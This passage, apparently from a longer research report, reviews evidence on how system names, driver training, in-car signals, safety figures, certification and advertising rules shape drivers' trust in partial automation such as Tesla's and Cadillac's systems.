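| Knew after the drive that it doesn't respond to cars behind | 89% | 69% |
| Share of time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Share of time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel when the system stopped steering | 6% | 23% |
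| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so driving hands-free was not misuse. Slow reactions are more worrying, but the evidence for them is the weakest in the table. Singer and Jenness set 4 seconds as the limit for an acceptable response, and by that test the two groups did not differ significantly.

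The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because the AutonoDrive material also had a livelier narrator and a picture of a smiling driver with her hands behind her head. But surveys suggest that names matter by themselves. In a 2020 survey by Teoh, people were more likely to think other activities were safe while using a system called Autopilot than while using Level 2 systems with other names.

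The drive narrowed the gap between the groups by increasing misplaced confidence. Afterwards, they differed significantly on only three of the eight collision situations, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident in five of the situations while the AutonoDrive group had become no more cautious. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve when its set speed was too high rose from 27% to 62%.

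The drivers had probably concluded from half an hour on a quiet motorway that the system was good, and they then trusted it in situations it couldn't handle. A modest name gives drivers more accurate expectations at first, but this advantage can fade with uneventful driving, just as drivers in the studies of adaptive cruise control forgot limits they never encountered.

### Training drivers

Most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction in partial automation and learn mainly by trial and error, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025). AAA's *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn't Make Perfect* (2022) reports that owners understood driver assistance better after six months of use, but not as well as people who had received a short, intensive hands-on session. Some owners still believed adaptive cruise control would react to stationary objects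 in their lane, such as construction cones. AAA also describes a small group who did not understand the system but were very sure they did.

Zhang and colleagues tested several kinds of training in two experiments with 60 drivers each. In one, everyone learned what the systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they fail. Some also answered questions and received feedback, while others heard about distraction and trusting the systems too much. In the other experiment, drivers trained by video or in a real car, and either watched or practised. Drivers in both experiments then used a simulator, where they faced situations in which they were supposed to switch the system off.

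Every kind of training improved drivers' knowledge. Feedback produced the largest gains in the first experiment, and training in a real car produced larger gains than video in the second. But drivers' decisions about when to switch the system off were not significantly better with any one kind of training than with the others. Each group had only about 15 or 20 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. The simulator results also can't show whether trained drivers make better decisions than untrained ones, because every participant received some training.

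Earlier research on training drivers is inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues review one study in which information from owners' manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over from a Level 2 system. In another study they review, simulator practice led to safer behaviour than a manual alone, but the system only warned of collisions and did not drive the car.

Some training may make drivers too comfortable. Singer and Jenness gave a third of their participants a printed guide, showed a third a video, and took the rest on a demonstration drive. The demonstration group found their training the most useful for learning to switch the system on. They later kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the guide group and 49% for the video group. They were also the least likely to retake the wheel within 4 seconds when the system stopped steering. A test drive that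 reassures buyers may therefore not prepare them to take over.

### Signals and explanations in the car

A car can show its driver what the system is doing. In the Cadillac, a light on the steering wheel is green while the system steers, pulses blue when the driver overrides it, and flashes red when the driver must take over. Such signals help only if drivers recognise them. In a 2020 study that Zhang and colleagues review, a training video helped people recognise the signals for lane centring but not those for adaptive cruise control.

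Explaining a fault in advance can protect trust for a short time. In the simulator study by Kraus et al., drivers who hadn't been told about the fault soon regained their trust, so the explanation had little lasting effect on how much drivers trusted the car. It may still have given the informed drivers a more accurate idea of when the system would fail.

The Cadillac also has a safeguard that works regardless of what the driver believes. A camera tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away for several seconds, the car gives a series of warnings, and if the driver ignores them all, it stops and calls for help. This makes it hard for a driver who wrongly believes that the system can drive alone to act on that belief for long. Singer and Jenness did not compare the car with one that lacked the camera, so their results don't show how much the safeguard helps.

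### Safety figures, incident data and certification

Safety figures seem to persuade people a little. In the South Korean experiments by Liu and colleagues, students rated their willingness to ride in a self-driving taxi out of 10. The rating was less than one point higher for a taxi five times as safe as the average driver than for one just as safe as the average driver. The two ratings come from different groups of students in separate studies, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

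A safety figure for a Level 2 system can lead people to trust the software too much. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's German website describes its system as "7x safer" than human drivers, with a footnote that the comparison is with an estimated American average. A reader who credits the improvement to the software alone, rather than to the software and a supervising driver, might conclude that it hardly needs supervision. Supervising it less would then remove one of the reasons for the good record.

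Researchers do not seem to have tested whether publishing incident data changes people's beliefs. Waymo publishes more of this data than its American rivals, yet the public's impression of the company worsened in 2026. People were also hearing about Waymo cars passing stopped school buses and blocking intersections, and few of them had probably looked at the data, so the decline doesn't show that publishing it is ineffective.

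Many people say that independent checks would reassure them. In a British survey by the consultancy DG Cities (*What makes a self-driving vehicle feel safe?*), 49.8% thought a yearly software inspection, modelled on Britain's MOT roadworthiness test, would increase trust, and 48.4% thought the same of independent software audits. But in the Norwegian experiment on shared self-driving vehicles, reading about safety approval had no significant effect. People may be poor judges of what would change their minds, or a real certificate may influence them more than a few sentences about an imaginary service.

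| Remedy | Best evidence | What changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain names and descriptions | Singer and Jenness, 90 drivers on a real road | Fewer false beliefs, less time with hands and feet away from the controls | Partly, over one drive |
| Driver training | Zhang and colleagues, 120 drivers in two experiments | Better knowledge, no clear improvement in decisions | Unknown |
| Explaining faults beforehand | Kraus et al., simulator | No significant drop in trust after a fault | Uninformed drivers soon caught up |
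| Safety figures | Liu and colleagues, students in South Korea | Slightly more willingness to ride | Unknown |
| Published incident data | No experiment | Unknown | Unknown |
| Independent certification | Aasvik and colleagues, survey experiment in Norway | No significant effect | – |

None of these researchers checked whether people later bought a system, subscribed to one or took a ride. Certification could also bring trust closer to performance without changing anyone's mind. If a demanding test kept poor systems off the road, people who trusted the cars without studying them would be right more often. In *Safety, trust, and liability*, the insurer Allianz proposes a "driving license" for autonomous systems that would set safety standards across the EU.

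### Rules on names and advertising

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla had broken state law by marketing its driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla's website had described a system designed to make whole trips with no action from the person in the driver's seat. A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department instead gave Tesla time to change its marketing. By February 2026, Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

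Tesla then sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the department had never proved that consumers were misled (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). AAA's surveys can't settle whether they were, because they covered the general public, including people who had never considered a Tesla, and grouped Autopilot with the names of other companies' systems. Still, the AutonoDrive experiment shows that an ambitious name and description can mislead people about a system's abilities even when they know they must supervise it.

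European regulators got a bigger name change from Tesla. When the Dutch authority approved Tesla's system in April 2026, it said that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving" (Claims Journal, *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*, 2026). In October, Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading. Tesla had offered in September to sell the system as "Tesla Assisted Driving", and Germany agreed to support EU-wide approval.

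The agreement also barred the car from exceeding the speed limit by more than 10%, whereas the version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allowed up to 50%. A software update on 4 November applied both the new name and the lower limit, according to 新浪网's *特斯拉完全自动驾驶名称被收回* (2026). Tesla kept the old name in the United States.

Lambert points out that, apart from the new name, Tesla's German page remained a translation of the American one. Tesla still promised there that the car would drive its owner almost anywhere under active supervision, and it ended the page with a section titled "The future is autonomous". In the AutonoDrive experiment, the pictures, tone and emphasis changed along with the name, so changing only the name may have less effect.

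In spring 2025, China told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as autonomous driving. By July 2026, its regulators were considering tighter oversight, according to Carrier Management (2026).

No published survey appears to show whether any of these measures changed drivers' beliefs. The drop in AAA's figure from 40% to 22% came before all of them. Researchers could have tested the effect of the European change by asking the same owners, before and after the November update, what the system can do. Comparing European owners with American ones would be less reliable, since the European version is more restricted.

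### What the survey of Chinese road users measured

A China Daily article from August 2026, *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap*, reports that 94% of Chinese road users feel safe in their everyday travel, 80 percentage points above industry professionals' assessment. It also warns that expectations may not match what intelligent vehicles can do. This may suggest that Chinese consumers expect too much of driver assistance, though the 94% figure is about everyday travel.

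The figures come from *Safety in motion*, an Economist Enterprise study supported by the brake manufacturer Brembo. The researchers surveyed 5,135 road users and 1,022 transport professionals in ten countries. Industrial Automation India's *Nine in ten people feel safe on the road* (2026), a press release for the study, shows that the 94% refers to day-to-day road travel in general, so it would include someone who feels safe on a bus or in an ordinary car. It doesn't measure how much Chinese consumers trust driver assistance, or whether they trust it too much.

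The size of the Chinese gap is also uncertain. An 80-point difference means only about 14% of the Chinese professionals shared the public's confidence, which could be as few as 14 people, given an average of about 100 professionals per country. The press release gives combined figures for China, Brazil and India, where 94% of users and 18% of professionals considered daily travel safe.

The study's more direct evidence about advertising comes from the professionals. Across the ten countries, 65% of them said that advertising may overstate what driver assistance can do, and 62% said it implies that users need to pay less attention. Asked about the main cause of safety problems, 30% chose misuse or misunderstanding of these systems. These are informed opinions about consumers. To find out what Chinese drivers expect, researchers would have to ask them which situations their cars can handle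 and compare the answers with the cars' real limits.

### Ignorance or accountability?

Many in the industry treat drivers' poor understanding as the main problem. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said in 2023 that helping consumers learn how, when and where to use these systems "will ultimately build trust". In another DG Cities survey, 40% of respondents said they had received too little information when they bought their car. The company wants dealers and manufacturers to explain the technology better (Autocar's *Quarter of motorists unhappy with ADAS as 'trust gap' widens*). The European branch of the motoring federation FIA found that drivers accept assistance most where they are well informed. Its leading example is Denmark, but drivers there also had good roads and were more familiar with the systems, either of which could explain the result.

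Bryan Reimer, who studies vehicle automation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks education is not enough. In 2023, he called for new ways to "proactively educate" potential users about the advantages and limits of automation. In June 2026, commenting on JD Power's finding that people understood automated vehicles better but were no more confident in them, he said the vehicles also needed "transparent performance data, governance guardrails and clear accountability". He recommended that cities and states expand services only where the evidence supports confidence.

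Reimer's argument is strongest for robotaxis, because passengers have to rely on the companies' crash figures. Passengers who learn what Level 4 means still can't tell whether a company reports its crashes honestly, and it's reasonable to doubt this after Cruise withheld details of a crash from regulators. A rule that requires companies to report crashes and punishes them for hiding any would give people a reason to believe a good record. It would also expose a bad record, and trust should then fall.

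Ignorance is a larger part of the problem with Level 2 systems, because the driver has to know when to step in. An owner would not learn from published crash rates that the car ignores vehicles alongside it. Owners can learn this through education, but there is little evidence from the training experiments that people drive better as a result, and a trouble-free journey can undo some of what they learned. A system that checks whether the driver is watching works even when the driver has forgotten the training.
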